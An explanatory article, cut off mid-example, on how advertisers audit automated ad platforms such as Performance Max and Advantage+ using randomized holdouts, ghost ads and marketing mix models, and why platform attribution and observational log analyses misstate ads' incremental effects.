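# Auditing automated decision systems with randomized holdouts and aggregate models: the evidence from advertising

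## How can anyone judge a system whose decisions are too many to inspect?

Companies such as Google and Meta sell advertising space through automated systems that choose an ad each time a person opens a page or scrolls down a feed. These systems make many millions of choices a day, so the businesses that pay for the ads cannot check them one at a time. Many businesses instead judge the system by its total effect. They withhold the ads from randomly chosen people or regions and compare sales, or they fit a statistical model to several years of overall spending and sales.

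*Advertising Measurement* (Wilbur, 2026), a set of teaching slides from the University of California, San Diego, describes advertising as the second industry to automate its trading, after finance. American online ad revenue grew from $132.3 billion in 2020 to $246.9 billion in 2024, and over 90% of online ad revenue passes through channels where software acts for both buyer and seller.

An optimizer is an automated system that makes many decisions to raise a measured score. Its overseer is whoever must judge it without being able to check each decision. In advertising, the overseer is usually the advertiser, and the optimizer belongs to an ad platform, the company that sells the ad space. The score is usually a count of conversions, meaning purchases, sign-ups or other outcomes the advertiser wants.

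### How an ad wins its place

When a shoe shop advertises on Meta, it chooses a goal, such as sales, sets a budget, describes the people it hopes to reach, and uploads pictures and text. Meta then runs a long series of auctions, according to *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025). Whenever a person is eligible to see an ad, the platform compares all the ads aimed at that person and shows the one with the highest total value. That value combines the advertiser's bid with a machine-learning model's estimate of how likely the ad is to get the outcome the advertiser asked for. The platform also adjusts for the ad's quality, based partly on users' past feedback.

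A simplified calculation shows why the prediction matters as much as the money. The shop will pay up to $20 for a purchase, and the model estimates a 0.1% chance that this person will buy shoes after seeing the ad, so showing it is worth 2 cents. A games company will pay only $3 for an installation, but the model estimates a 1% chance of one, so the game ad is worth 3 cents and wins.

The system predicts whether a person will buy, not whether the ad will affect that decision. Wilbur notes that platforms optimize for total conversions rather than the extra ones that ads cause. Someone who already has shoes in an online basket is likely to buy them, so showing them an ad may make no difference. An optimizer can therefore greatly increase the number of conversions it is credited with while causing few extra purchases.

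### Performance Max and Advantage+ in late 2026

Google launched Performance Max, its most automated advertising product, in 2021, and it had over a million advertisers by 2025. *Explaining Performance Max* (Rijo, 2026) describes it largely by the features it removed. Older campaigns had separate ads, grouped under keywords, for each place they might run, while a Performance Max campaign has no individual ads. The advertiser supplies a budget, a conversion goal, headlines, images, videos, and hints about likely customers, which Google treats as suggestions rather than limits. Google's systems then choose where to compete (Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and so on), what to bid and which headline to pair with which picture. They also make a video if the advertiser doesn't supply one.

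Advertisers now get more reports than they once did. Google's *Evaluate Performance Max Results* lists reports on the search terms that triggered ads, on each image and headline, on audiences and on channels. The channel report gives cost, clicks and credited conversions for each channel, such as YouTube or Search. A placement report shows which sites ads ran on and how often they appeared there. Google's *Find or create placement reports for your Performance Max campaigns* warns against using it to evaluate performance and recommends it for brand safety, which means keeping ads away from unsuitable content. None of these reports shows the individual auctions with the predictions and bids behind them.

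Advertisers' controls have also grown, but more slowly. Advertisers can block search terms and brands. On October 14, 2026, Google added a way to mark some channels as low priority and cap their share of the daily budget (Rijo, 2026, *Channel prioritization*). In Performance Max, this feature covers search partners (other companies' sites that carry Google's search ads) and the Display Network of outside websites. Google's own properties stay in one bundle, so an advertiser cannot rank YouTube below Search. The caps are "best-effort", and spending may sometimes exceed them. Nordqvist (2026) reported in *Google Ads gives marketers a way to limit spending on secondary channels* that the controls were still rolling out on December 1.

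Meta's counterpart is Advantage+. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) describes a system in which the advertiser also provides an objective, a budget, a country and some material, and the system decides who sees which version, where and at what price. Meta's *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales, App, and Leads* states that a campaign counts as Advantage+ only if the advertiser leaves budget, audience and placement all to the automation. Advertisers still have some control. For example, a shop can limit spending on existing customers by splitting the campaign in two and capping one part. Meta is moving toward further automation, and *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026) describes a platform to which advertisers bring only context and guidance.

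Burtch and colleagues report that Meta's ad ranking uses a profile of 72 numbers for each user, which condenses information such as pages liked and ads clicked. When an advertiser tests two ads against each other, the public interface gives a much coarser view, breaking down the audience by age and gender.

### Three ways to check

A reviewer who inspected one decision per second, eight hours a day, would need about 35 working days to get through a million ads, as well as records that the platform does not provide. Even with those records, an advertiser could learn almost nothing from a single decision. Wilbur puts the share of people who do not convert at 99.5% to 99.9% for typical ads, so well-chosen and badly chosen ads alike nearly always result in no sale. A choice that looks odd may also be a good one. Google points out that a channel with a poor average return can still offer the best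 available return in a particular auction. Inspection does work for obvious faults, such as an ad placed next to offensive content or shown for an irrelevant search.

Reading the platform's own reports is much cheaper. Those reports depend on attribution, meaning rules that credit a sale to an ad because the buyer saw or clicked it. Google's *About Performance Max campaigns* describes its attribution as favoring "the most incremental touchpoints", meaning the contacts that led to extra sales. But the trade publication PPC Land points out that no attribution model, including the data-driven kind, establishes that the sale would not have happened without the ad. The platform also has a conflict of interest, because the company that spends the advertiser's money also, in Wilbur's words, "tells you how well it did".

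The remaining option is to measure the system's total effect without inspecting individual decisions. This effect, called the incremental effect or incrementality, is the number of sales that happened with the system running minus the number that would have happened without it. The second number is the hard one to determine.

### What would have happened anyway

Each person the shoe shop might reach has two potential outcomes, one if the shop's ads can reach them and one if they cannot. Each outcome is 1 if the person buys and 0 if they do not. The effect of the advertising on that person is the first outcome minus the second. It is 1 if the ads cause a purchase, 0 if they change nothing, and −1 if they put the person off buying.

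Nobody can observe both numbers for the same person. The unobserved number is called the counterfactual, and the impossibility of seeing it is called the fundamental problem of causal inference. Wilbur describes this as a missing-data problem that no model can fully resolve.

Comparing people who saw the ads with people who did not usually gives a wrong estimate of the ads' effect, because the optimizer shows ads to people who already look likely to buy. If 0.6% of the first group buys and 0.4% of the second, the ads appear to have raised the purchase rate by 50%, but that figure also includes the difference in how likely the two groups were to buy anyway.

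Random assignment separates the effect of the ads from other differences between people. If something equivalent to a coin toss decides who is eligible for the ads, the two groups will be alike, apart from chance differences, in everything else, including income, habits and whether they already have shoes in their baskets. The held-out group's purchases can then be used to estimate what the eligible group would have bought without ads. Comparing the groups gives an average effect, the mean of all those 1s, 0s and −1s, but doesn't identify which people the ads influenced.

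Burtch and colleagues checked how well random assignment works in practice. In each of 3,204 experiments in which Meta had withheld a campaign from randomly chosen users, they compared the two groups on 86 characteristics. About 5% of the comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level, which is what chance alone produces. The check is very large and its result is reassuring, but it comes from an interested party. Four of the five authors work for Meta, at least part-time, and they used data that earlier researchers could not get.

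Chance always affects an experiment's result, so a careful report includes a confidence interval. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the 95% intervals would contain the true effect. The interval's width can matter more than the estimate in the middle. Wilbur asks readers to imagine that ads brought in $1.50 of extra revenue per dollar spent, first with an interval from $1.45 to $1.55 and then with one from −$1.10 to $4.10. The second interval is so wide that the ads could have been very profitable or could have driven customers away, so a manager can hardly act on it.

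### A campaign with half the audience held out

Suppose the shop's campaign could reach 2,000,000 people. A random draw makes half of them eligible for the ads and holds out the other half. The campaign costs $60,000. Over the following weeks, the eligible half makes 21,000 purchases and the held-out half makes 20,000. In its report, the platform attributes 6,000 sales to the ads.

The groups are the same size, so subtracting one group's purchases from the other's gives an estimate of about 1,000 purchases caused by the ads. Each group's count would typically vary by about 140 through luck (roughly the square root of 20,000), and the difference between the two counts by about 200. Allowing about twice that difference on either side of 1,000 gives an interval of 600 to 1,400. Suppose also that the shop earns $25 on each purchase before advertising costs.

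| | Platform's count | Experiment's estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales from the ads | 6,000 | 1,000 | 600 to 1,400 |
| Cost per sale | $10 | $60 | $43 to $100 |
| Profit after ad costs | $90,000 | −$35,000 | −$45,000 to −$25,000 |

Both counts can be arithmetically correct, because about 6,000 buyers saw or clicked an ad and about 5,000 of them would have bought the shoes anyway. The interval is fairly wide, but the campaign loses money at every point in it, so the shop can still draw a firm conclusion. If the shop had earned $60 per purchase, the same experiment would have left it unsure whether the ads were profitable.

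Platforms' reporting errors sometimes work against them. Measured, a firm that sells measurement services, reported in May 2026 that platform figures can understate the effect of YouTube ads by as much as a factor of four, according to PPC Land.

The million people without ads are a holdout. A platform can hold out individuals because it knows who its users are. An advertiser acting alone can instead hold out whole regions, as eBay did to evaluate search advertising across some 100 million keywords. Google's *About Performance Max experiments* describes a built-in test of how many conversions a Performance Max campaign adds to an advertiser's other campaigns. A holdout of any kind tests the bids, predictions and pictures together. If the ads work, the shop loses the sales they would have produced among the people held out, about 1,000 in this example.

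Top-down models need no holdout. The best known is the marketing mix model, which relates total sales to spending on each channel over several years, adjusting for seasons, prices and the state of the economy. It can cover television and billboards as well as Google and Meta, and it mostly uses figures the advertiser already has. Its weakness is that businesses choose when to spend. A shop that advertises most in December will find that sales rise with advertising, even though they would have risen that month anyway. PPC Land reports that the Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry body, rates experiments as strong on causes but narrow in scope, and these models as broad in scope but weak on causes.

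### What it takes to hold an optimizer to account

An overseer holds an optimizer to account when it can detect a failure, measure how large it is, trace it far enough to act, and impose a consequence, so measurement alone does not make a system accountable.

The shoe shop has managed the first two, since it knows that the campaign loses money and roughly how much. Tracing the loss is harder because the figure of 1,000 sales covers the whole campaign. The search partners may have wasted the money, or the system may have spent it on loyal customers. To find out, the shop needs something it can change and test again, but it doesn't need an explanation of each auction. If this were a Performance Max campaign, the shop could set search partners to 0% of the budget and repeat the experiment. It could not do the same for YouTube, which Google keeps in the bundle with Search.

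Wilbur advises advertisers to know what profit their ads make and to take their spending elsewhere if it is too low. The shop can cut its budget right away. How much that would affect the platform is less certain, because a few very large firms increasingly dominate online ad sales, and a small retailer that leaves one of them may have few other places to find its customers.

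## Why are the system's own reports and logs not enough?

A holdout loses an advertiser some sales, takes weeks and needs a large audience. The platform's report on credited sales is free, and the platform keeps detailed records of what its users saw, clicked and bought. If the report were accurate, or if an analyst could work out the ads' effect from the records, an advertiser would rarely need to withhold ads from anyone.

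### How a sale gets credited to an ad

Attribution starts from a list of a buyer's contacts with a business's ads. Last-click attribution gives the whole sale to the last ad the buyer clicked, while multi-touch attribution divides it among several ads. View-through attribution also counts ads that the buyer saw without clicking. These rules need a time limit, called a window. One long-standing Meta setting, "7-day click, 1-day view", counts a purchase if the buyer clicked the ad in the previous seven days or saw it in the previous day (Haus, *Meta is changing its attribution settings*).

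Suppose a woman sees the shoe shop's ad on Instagram one morning and scrolls past it. That evening she searches for the shop on Google, clicks its ad and buys a pair. A last-click rule credits the sale to Google, but Meta's setting also counts it because she saw the Instagram ad within a day of buying, so the two platforms can report two sales when the shop made one.

Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2015), in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, pointed to two assumptions, common in click-based models, that cause errors in opposite directions. The first is that an ad nobody clicked had no effect, which leaves out the sales that ads cause without a click, including sales in physical stores. The second is that an ad caused any purchase that followed a click on it, which credits the ad with sales that would have happened anyway. For example, a person who types "rental car" into a search engine is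 fairly likely to reserve a car whether or not an ad appears.

The platform can also change its rules for crediting sales to ads. According to PPC Land, on March 3, 2026, Meta redefined what counts as a click when it credits website and in-store sales. A change like that can raise or lower the number of credited sales even if the ads work as they did before.

### Why an optimizer seeks out likely buyers

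The optimizer also uses credited sales as its score, so the way sales are attributed to ads can affect who sees them. Haus, which sells measurement services, warns that a new attribution setting on Meta probably changes more than reporting.

Suppose a platform earns $20 for every purchase that follows an ad, whether or not the ad caused it. A regular customer has a 10% chance of buying shoes this week without an ad and a 10.5% chance with one. A newcomer has a 1% chance without an ad and a 3% chance with one. The platform can expect $2.10 from showing the ad to the regular and $0.60 from showing it to the newcomer, so an optimizer that maximizes this revenue will choose the regular, even though the ad causes only 5 extra sales per 1,000 regulars, compared with 20 per 1,000 newcomers.

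The shop might try to correct for this by paying less per credited sale. At $10 a sale, the platform would expect to earn $1.05 from showing the ad to the regular and $0.30 from showing it to the newcomer. The shop would waste less money on each ad, but the platform would still prefer to show it to the regular.

Likely buyers are sometimes the right audience, however. In *Incentive Misalignments in Programmatic Advertising*, Frick, Belo and Telang (2023) used a theoretical model to show that the conflict between advertiser and platform depends on whom the ads persuade. Both want to reach the same people if ads work best on those already likely to buy. But if ads work best on unlikely buyers, the platform will spend the advertiser's money on people the advertiser would not have chosen.

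Frick and colleagues then ran a randomized field experiment on 208,538 consumers to see which case applied. The campaign used retargeting, which means showing a firm's ads on other websites to people who have already visited its own. The platform's contract rewarded it for targeting consumers who were more likely to purchase, and it did so. The experiment found no evidence that the ads worked better on those consumers. The welfare analysis suggests that the platform's bidding reduced both the firm's profit and total welfare.

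This is good evidence that the conflict exists in practice, though it comes from a single campaign, and finding no evidence of a stronger effect does not show that the effects were equal. The problem is probably worst in retargeting, since many people who have just visited a shop's website are already close to buying. An optimizer has fewer such people to find in a campaign aimed at strangers.

As a remedy, Frick and colleagues propose that the firm estimate how likely each consumer is to buy and how responsive each is to ads, then let the platform target only the consumers who would be profitable. The firm would need an experiment to estimate responsiveness reliably, so the remedy still depends on holdouts. It also requires a platform that lets advertisers restrict targeting in this way. Performance Max would be a poor fit because it uses an advertiser's audience hints only as suggestions.

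### Attribution as a moral hazard problem

An advertiser that pays per display of an ad rather than per sale can run into the same trouble. Huang (2024), in *Attribution and Compensation Design in Online Advertising*, treats it as moral hazard, a problem that can arise when one party pays another to act on its behalf but cannot observe what the other does. Here, the party acting is a publisher, a site that sells ad space. The publisher knows more about its users than the advertiser does, and it decides which of them see the ad. The advertiser sees only the credited sales, and it bids more for space on sites that earned more credit in the past.

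Huang illustrates the problem with two equally large groups of users. Everyone in group A will convert with or without the ad. In group B, half will convert if they see the ad, and nobody will otherwise. The advertiser uses last-touch attribution, which gives all the credit for a conversion to the last publisher to show the ad. In this example, the same publisher is always last. The advertiser bids $4 times that publisher's credited conversion rate for each display, so the publisher's choice of which users see the ad in one period sets the bid it receives in the next.

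| Who sees the ad | Credited conversion rate | Next bid per display | Conversions caused per 100 people shown the ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A only | 100% | $4 | 0 |
| Both groups | 75% | $3 | 25 |
| Group B only | 50% | $2 | 50 |

The publisher gets the highest bid by showing the ad only to people the ad cannot influence. Showing it only to group B causes the most conversions per display, but the advertiser's next bid is then $2, the same as if the publisher had shown the ad to nobody and the advertiser had no record to use.

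In Huang's full model, several publishers each give up something by showing the ad, mainly the money they could have made from a different one. Each publisher decides without knowing what the others have chosen. Huang shows that when an advertiser keeps adjusting its bids to past credit, publishers face the same incentives as under a fixed contract that pays for particular outcomes. This makes it possible to compare attribution rules as if they were contracts and look for the best one.

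The best contract pays a publisher for a conversion only if the user saw the ad there and nowhere else. This result depends on the assumption that when an ad is cheap for one publisher to show, it tends to be cheap for the others too. Huang checked this assumption against data. If several publishers showed the ad to the same person, it was probably cheap for each of them, so the advertiser does not need to pay much to get it shown.

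To quantify the model, Huang placed randomized bids with two major publishers on behalf of an unnamed advertiser, then simulated the advertiser's profits under different rules. The best contract raised return on investment by roughly 20–40% compared with standard attribution. Simple rules that credit only the first or last publisher also did better than rules that divide the credit, including those based on estimated causal effects. Fairer attribution may therefore not solve the problem, because a more accurate division of credit can give publishers worse incentives.

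The 20–40% gain comes from a simulation, and nobody has shown that real publishers would respond as the model predicts. An advertiser also can't learn from the contract how many sales its ads caused. In the example with groups A and B, the only publisher would still collect payment for everyone in group A.

### Sales that attribution gives to other channels

Attribution can also give an ad platform too little credit. Meta's white paper *Building a suite of truth* draws on 307 studies that 54 advertisers ran between March 2022 and November 2024. The studies compared the number of conversions Meta's ads caused, according to holdout experiments on Meta's users, with the number that rules-based attribution credited to Meta. At the median, attribution credited other channels with 31% of the conversions that Meta's ads had caused. If Meta's ads caused 1,000 sales, attribution would then credit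 Meta with only 690, and the advertiser would have to multiply that figure by about 1.45 to correct it.

This is probably because last-click rules credit the last click before a purchase, which is often on a search ad. Social and video ads may first interest people in a product without getting a click, as the Instagram ad may have done for the woman who bought shoes. The white paper also cites survey research in which Gen Z consumers were twice as likely as other age groups to buy without clicking on an ad.

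The shoe shop had the opposite problem. The platform counted 6,000 sales as its own, but its ads caused only about 1,000. The two results are compatible because the shop was looking at the platform's count of its own sales, while Meta's complaint is about rules that divide sales between channels. An advertiser can easily have both problems if the platform overcounts the sales it caused and a web analytics tool undercounts them.

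Comparing totals can also hide errors that cancel out. The 690 credited sales might include 290 to people who would have bought anyway. Attribution would then have credited only 400 of the 1,000 sales that the ads caused and missed 600, not the 310 implied by the totals. Multiplying by 1.45 would still give the right total, but the credited sales would badly mislead an advertiser who used them to decide which customers or ads to spend more on.

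Meta has an interest in this finding because it sells the ads that it says advertisers undervalue, and the white paper recommends Meta's own measurement tools. The paper describes the 307 studies only in a footnote and doesn't explain how Meta selected them or how much the results varied around the median. The direction of the error is plausible, but the 31% figure is less trustworthy than one from a study with published methods.

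Even if 1.45 is the right multiplier for the median advertiser, it may be far off for a particular campaign. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2026), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, found that last-click attribution with a seven-day window explained only 19% of the variation in incremental conversions per dollar across 2,226 Meta experiments. Even so, decisions based on last-click attribution differed from decisions based on the experiments in only 12–20% of campaigns.

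### Can detailed logs replace an experiment?

Attribution rules use very little of the data a platform has. An analyst could use more of it by comparing the purchases of users who saw an ad with those of users who did not but were alike in every other recorded way. Brett Gordon, Florian Zettelmeyer and two Facebook researchers published a test of such methods in 2019, using 15 Facebook experiments. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) repeated the test on a far larger scale, with newer methods and many more facts about each user.

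The study used 663 pairs of test and control groups from 563 American experiments that began between November 2019 and March 2020. Each experiment had at least a million users in its test group, and the median one ran for 30 days and covered 7.4 million users. Advertisers often track several outcomes, such as page views, additions to a basket and purchases, so the study had 1,673 results to check.

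Gordon and colleagues treated each experiment's result as the correct answer. They then ignored the control group, as if the advertiser had run an ordinary campaign without one, and used the people in the test group who had not seen the ad as the comparison instead. In the median test group, 77% of users had seen the ad. The other 23% had not, perhaps because they had not opened Facebook, another advertiser had won the auction, or they had stopped scrolling too soon.

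The logs held over 5,000 facts about each user, including age, number of friends, recent activity on ads, thousands of possible interests, and up to a month of past conversions with the advertiser. They also included Facebook's own prediction, from its ad auctions, of how likely the user was to respond to the ad. According to Gordon and colleagues, these data were richer than what advertisers or their measurement partners can typically get.

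The researchers tried two ways of adjusting for differences between the users who saw the ad and those who did not:

- Propensity score matching begins with a neural network that estimates each user's probability of seeing the ad. The researchers sorted users into 100 bands by that probability and compared conversion rates within each band. They then averaged the differences, giving more weight to bands where more people had seen the ad.
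- Double machine learning adds another network, which predicts whether each user will convert. In essence, the method removes whatever the recorded facts can explain about who saw the ad and who converted, and looks for a relationship in what is left. The researchers trained the networks on two-thirds of the users and applied them to the remaining third, in rotation, so that a network never made predictions about users it had learned from.

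Both methods require unconfoundedness, which means that among users with the same recorded facts, seeing the ad is unrelated to how likely they were to convert without it. The researchers could not verify this from the logs, so they needed experiments to check the methods' results.

They expressed each effect as a lift, the percentage by which the ads raised the conversion rate of the people who saw them. If 1.05% of those people bought something and 1% would have without the ads, the lift is 5%. The median lifts were as follows.

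| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For late outcomes, even the better method gave a median lift almost five times as large as the experiments did. Noise in the experiments does not explain the gap, although about 40% of their lifts for late outcomes were not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the 1,218 cases where the experiment found a statistically significant lift, the estimate from double machine learning differed significantly from it 75% of the time.

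Dividing every estimate by five would not fix this, because some estimates were too high and others too low. Gordon and colleagues ranked the late outcomes by experimental lift and split them into ten groups. In the fifth group, where the typical lift was about 4%, the middle half of the estimates from double machine learning ranged from −62% to 41%. An advertiser relying on these estimates could have concluded that effective ads were driving customers away.

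In roughly four-fifths of cases, the adjusted estimates were closer to the experimental result than a plain comparison of people who had and had not seen the ad. The adjustments worked better for campaigns that sought new customers than for retargeting, which Frick and colleagues studied. The errors remained large even where the adjustments worked best.

The task is hard partly because the effects are tiny. For late outcomes, the median experiment found about 2 extra conversions per 10,000 people who saw the ads. If the two groups still differ by 1 in 1,000 in how likely they were to convert without the ads, that remaining difference is five times the size of the effect.

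Gordon and colleagues think the failure is "more of a 'data problem' than a 'model problem'". Facebook decides who sees an ad in each auction using information that it keeps updating, but the researchers had only snapshots of that information. Most of the data on each user dated from the Sunday before the experiment began, and Facebook's prediction came from the first auction in which it considered showing that user the ad.

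Suppose two users look identical on that Sunday, and ten days later one of them starts shopping for running shoes. Facebook's system may detect this, raise its prediction for that user and show them the ad. If the user then buys a pair, the analyst sees two matching people, one who saw the ad and bought shoes and one who did neither, and attributes the difference to the ad.

To correct for this, an analyst would need to know, for every auction, how likely the ad was to take part, to win, and then to appear on the user's screen. Platforms typically do not keep all that information. Gordon and colleagues estimate that Facebook runs billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points. They doubt that a company could justify the cost of storing that data for measurement when an experiment is often cheaper.

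This diagnosis is plausible but unproven, because the researchers had no auction-level data to test it with. They cite one encouraging case, a 2021 working paper in which Tunuguntla used detailed records from a purpose-built bidding system and recovered the same effect as an experiment. It is unclear whether that would work on a platform as complicated as Facebook's.

A better model would not necessarily help either. These methods compare people who saw the ad with similar people who did not, so something close to chance must decide who sees it. If a model could predict perfectly who would see the ad, the people who saw it could not be matched with similar people who did not.

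All three researchers had ties to the company. Moakler worked for Meta and owned its stock, and Gordon and Zettelmeyer became part-time employees, working three hours a week, to get access to the data. Their main result is unflattering to Facebook because it means that sophisticated analyses tend to exaggerate what its ads achieve, but it also supports the use of experiments, which Facebook offers to advertisers.

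The experiments are almost seven years old, and the exact errors may be different today, but recent work still does not rely on logs alone. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (Lewis, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines machine learning with randomized trials, because models trained only on observational data might give biased estimates. Gordon and Zettelmeyer also helped write this paper, so it is not independent confirmation, but it shows that Amazon chose to keep running experiments even though it has its own shopping records.

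## How does withholding ads from randomly chosen people work?

To run a lift test on Meta, an advertiser picks a campaign and decides what share of people to hold out, and Meta runs the rest of the test. An outsider could not run the same experiment, because only the platform can withhold an ad just before it appears. Burtch and colleagues describe how Meta runs these tests, and found the two groups well balanced in 3,204 of them.

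### From assignment to result

1. Meta assigns people at random. It gives each test its own random number, attaches that number to every user's identifier, and puts the result through a hash function, a formula that turns its input into an effectively random number. Meta uses these numbers to sort people into the two groups, in the proportions the advertiser asked for. Because every test has a different random number, a person's group in one test has no bearing on their group in another.
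2. People in the eligible group go through normal delivery. The optimizer predicts, bids and chooses as it would without a test, so many of them never see the ad.
3. People in the held-out group go through the same process until the last moment. If the shoe shop's ad wins the auction for one of them, Meta removes it just before display and shows the next-best ad.
4. Meta counts conversions in both groups, starting from each person's first opportunity to see the ad. The count includes people who never saw it, and purchases that attribution would not credit to it.

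Removing the ad so late keeps the comparison fair, because the optimizer's choices about whom to target affect both groups alike. It also gives the shop a realistic picture of what would happen without the campaign. The replacement ad might come from a rival shoe shop, which could then win customers the shop's own ad would have kept.

Meta then reports the extra conversions per person with a 90% interval. It calls a result "highly conclusive" if it calculates a more than 90% probability that the effect is above zero. That is a loose standard, since roughly one in ten campaigns with no effect would pass it by chance.

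### What should the held-out people see instead?

Many people who are eligible for an ad never see it, so their purchases provide no information about its effect. It would be better to compare the people who saw the ad with the held-out people who would have seen it, but a platform's records don't normally identify that second group.

An older solution is to show the held-out group a public-service ad, such as a charity appeal, wherever the shop's ad would have gone. Anyone who sees the appeal would, in theory, have seen the shoe ad. But someone has to pay for the space. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2016), in *Ghost Ads*, calculated that public-service ads would have made the experiment 43% more expensive for an online sports retailer that spent $30,500 on a campaign and held out 30% of people.

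Bias is a worse problem than cost. An optimizer treats the charity appeal like any other ad and shows it to the people most likely to respond to it. Johnson and colleagues imagine a luxury shoe brand that shows its control group an appeal for rescuing sea turtles. The optimizer shows the shoe ad mainly to women who visit fashion sites, and the appeal mainly to men who visit nature sites. Even if the shoe ad had no effect, the people who saw it would buy more of the shoes than the people who saw the appeal.

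Google had a workaround that disguised the two ads as one, so its system could not deliver them differently. The groups then matched, but each mixed people the system classified as shoe lovers with people it classified as nature lovers. The test no longer covered just the audience the shoe ad would have reached by itself.

Ghost ads avoid both the bias and the cost of buying space for a charity. When someone in the held-out group opens a page, the platform runs a simulated auction that includes the shoe ad. If the shoe ad wins, the platform records a "ghost" ad, then runs a real auction without the shoe ad and shows the person the winner. The analyst gets a list of held-out people who would have seen the shoe ad.

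A website on Google's display network can reject an ad after the auction. Google would learn of a rejection only in the eligible group, where it sent the ad, so the two lists would no longer match. Google therefore runs the simulated auction for both groups and compares the people in each group who it predicts will see the ad. In the sports retailer's campaign, 99.9% of the people Google predicted would see the ad did see it, and Google failed to predict only 3.2% of those who saw it.

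That campaign used retargeting, where Frick and colleagues found a platform targeting likely buyers at the advertiser's expense. The retailer's ads still caused an estimated total of about 1,132 extra purchases in two weeks, according to the 2016 draft, with a 95% interval of roughly 720 to 1,540. In the version that Johnson and the same co-authors published in 2017, the ads raised purchases by 10.5% and website visits by 17.2%. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2017) also found increases when they analyzed 432 experiments on Google's network in *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover*. The median increases were 17% in site visits and 8% in conversions.

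Ghost ads match the two groups reliably only up to the first ad. If that ad prompts someone to visit the shop's website, the optimizer may show that person many more, and the platform cannot know which held-out people would have reacted the same way. An analyst can therefore compare people who saw at least one ad with people who would have seen at least one, but comparing people who saw ten ads with people who have ten recorded ghost ads would be biased.

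The simplest approach is to compare everyone eligible with everyone held out, which gives the intent-to-treat effect. It needs no charity appeals or simulated auctions, and it is unbiased because it relies only on the random assignment. However, people who never saw the ad add noise, and they can make up 97% or more of the total. For the sports retailer, the intent-to-treat estimate was 1,861 extra purchases, with an interval of about 650 to 3,070. This interval is roughly three times as wide as the one from ghost ads, and matching the precision of ghost ads would have taken an experiment almost nine times as large.

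Meta removes the ad at the last moment, much as Google does, but it uses the intent-to-treat comparison. Ghost ads are the better choice for an advertiser whose platform offers them, but they are hard to build. Johnson and colleagues had spent three years on Google's version and were still working on it.

### The effect on people who saw the ad

An intent-to-treat effect can look tiny because it is an average that includes many people the ad never reached. An advertiser can convert it into the average effect on those who saw the ad:

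effect on people who saw the ad = intent-to-treat effect ÷ share of eligible people who saw the ad

To see why, call that share *s*. The intent-to-treat effect is *s* times the average effect on people who saw the ad, plus (1 − *s*) times the average effect on everyone else. If an ad cannot affect people who do not see it, the second term is zero, so dividing the intent-to-treat effect by *s* gives the average effect on people who saw the ad.

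The shoe shop's ads caused about 1,000 extra purchases among a million eligible people, an intent-to-treat effect of 1 per 1,000. Suppose 200,000 of those people, or 20%, saw an ad. Dividing 1 per 1,000 by 0.2 gives 5 extra purchases per 1,000 people who saw one. The total is still 1,000 purchases, and the result is no more certain. The interval of 600 to 1,400 purchases becomes 3 to 7 per 1,000.

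The formula's assumption can fail when people who saw the ad influence people who did not. If a woman who saw the ad recommends the shoes to a flatmate who did not, the flatmate may buy a pair as a result. If the flatmate is in the eligible group, the formula counts that purchase as part of the ad's effect on the people who saw it. If the flatmate is in the held-out group, the purchase makes the ads look less effective than they were.

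The formula also requires that nobody in the held-out group sees the ad. Google's test with the sports retailer identified people by cookies, small files that websites store in a browser. Each device had its own cookies, so someone with a phone and a laptop could be in both groups. Johnson and colleagues therefore regard their estimates as lower bounds.

### What a good result certifies

If the shop's ads caused 5 extra purchases per 1,000 people who saw them, that figure reflects the combined effect of the ads, the optimizer and the audience. Burtch and colleagues say that a lift test's estimate is specific to the collection of ads, the campaign's settings and the people the ads reached. The estimate may not hold on another platform that reaches different people. For example, an excellent ad could get the same result as a weak one if the optimizer showed the excellent ad to loyal customers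 and the weak one to promising newcomers.

A weak result is just as hard to interpret. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) describes a case in which the optimizer shows the ad more often to people who are likely to buy anyway. The measured effect is then smaller than the effect the ad would have had on the whole audience the advertiser described. An advertiser that replaced the ad would be mistaken, because the weak result came from the optimizer's selection of people.

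If the shop is running a second campaign, a held-out person may see an ad from that campaign instead, so the test partly compares one campaign with the other. Johnson and colleagues suggest running one campaign at a time or aiming each at different people.

A lift test cannot show whether any single decision to show an ad was right. If the ads discouraged nobody from buying, 1,000 extra purchases among 200,000 people mean that 199 out of every 200 people who saw an ad behaved as they would have without it. The total could be the same even if the optimizer chose very well for a tenth of the 200,000 people and wasted the money it spent on the rest.

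### Why comparing two ads is different

Meta also offers A/B tests, in which an advertiser compares two or more ads or campaigns. As in a lift test, Meta assigns people to groups at random. Each group can see only one of the ads or campaigns being compared. But an A/B test has no held-out group, and Meta counts only the conversions that attribution credits to each ad.

Burtch and colleagues give the example of ad A, which costs $250 and gets 20 conversions, and ad B, which costs $180 and gets 30. Ad A therefore costs $12.50 per conversion and ad B costs $6. Meta simulates the result many times to account for chance and picks the ad that most often has the lower cost per conversion. The shop learns which ad is likely to get credited conversions at a lower cost, but not whether either ad caused any sales or whether ad B is more persuasive.

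Divergent delivery, in which the optimizer shows two ads to different kinds of people, makes it hard to tell which ad is more persuasive. Random assignment makes the people *eligible* for each ad alike, but the optimizer then selects different kinds of people from each group to see the ad. Braun and Schwartz use the example of a landscaper deciding whether to present the business as attractive or as environmentally friendly. The optimizer might show the environmental ad to people who comment on nature photos and the other ad to people interested in crafts and decor. If the environmental ad does better, the reason could be its message, or nature lovers could be more responsive to any ad for this landscaper.

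Divergent delivery can make the worse ad appear better. Braun and Schwartz imagine an audience of "Poets" and "Quants", whom the platform can tell apart but the advertiser cannot. The effects below can be read as extra sales per 10,000 people who see the ad.

| | Ad A | Ad B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on Poets | 12 | 8 |
| Effect on Quants | 31 | 29 |
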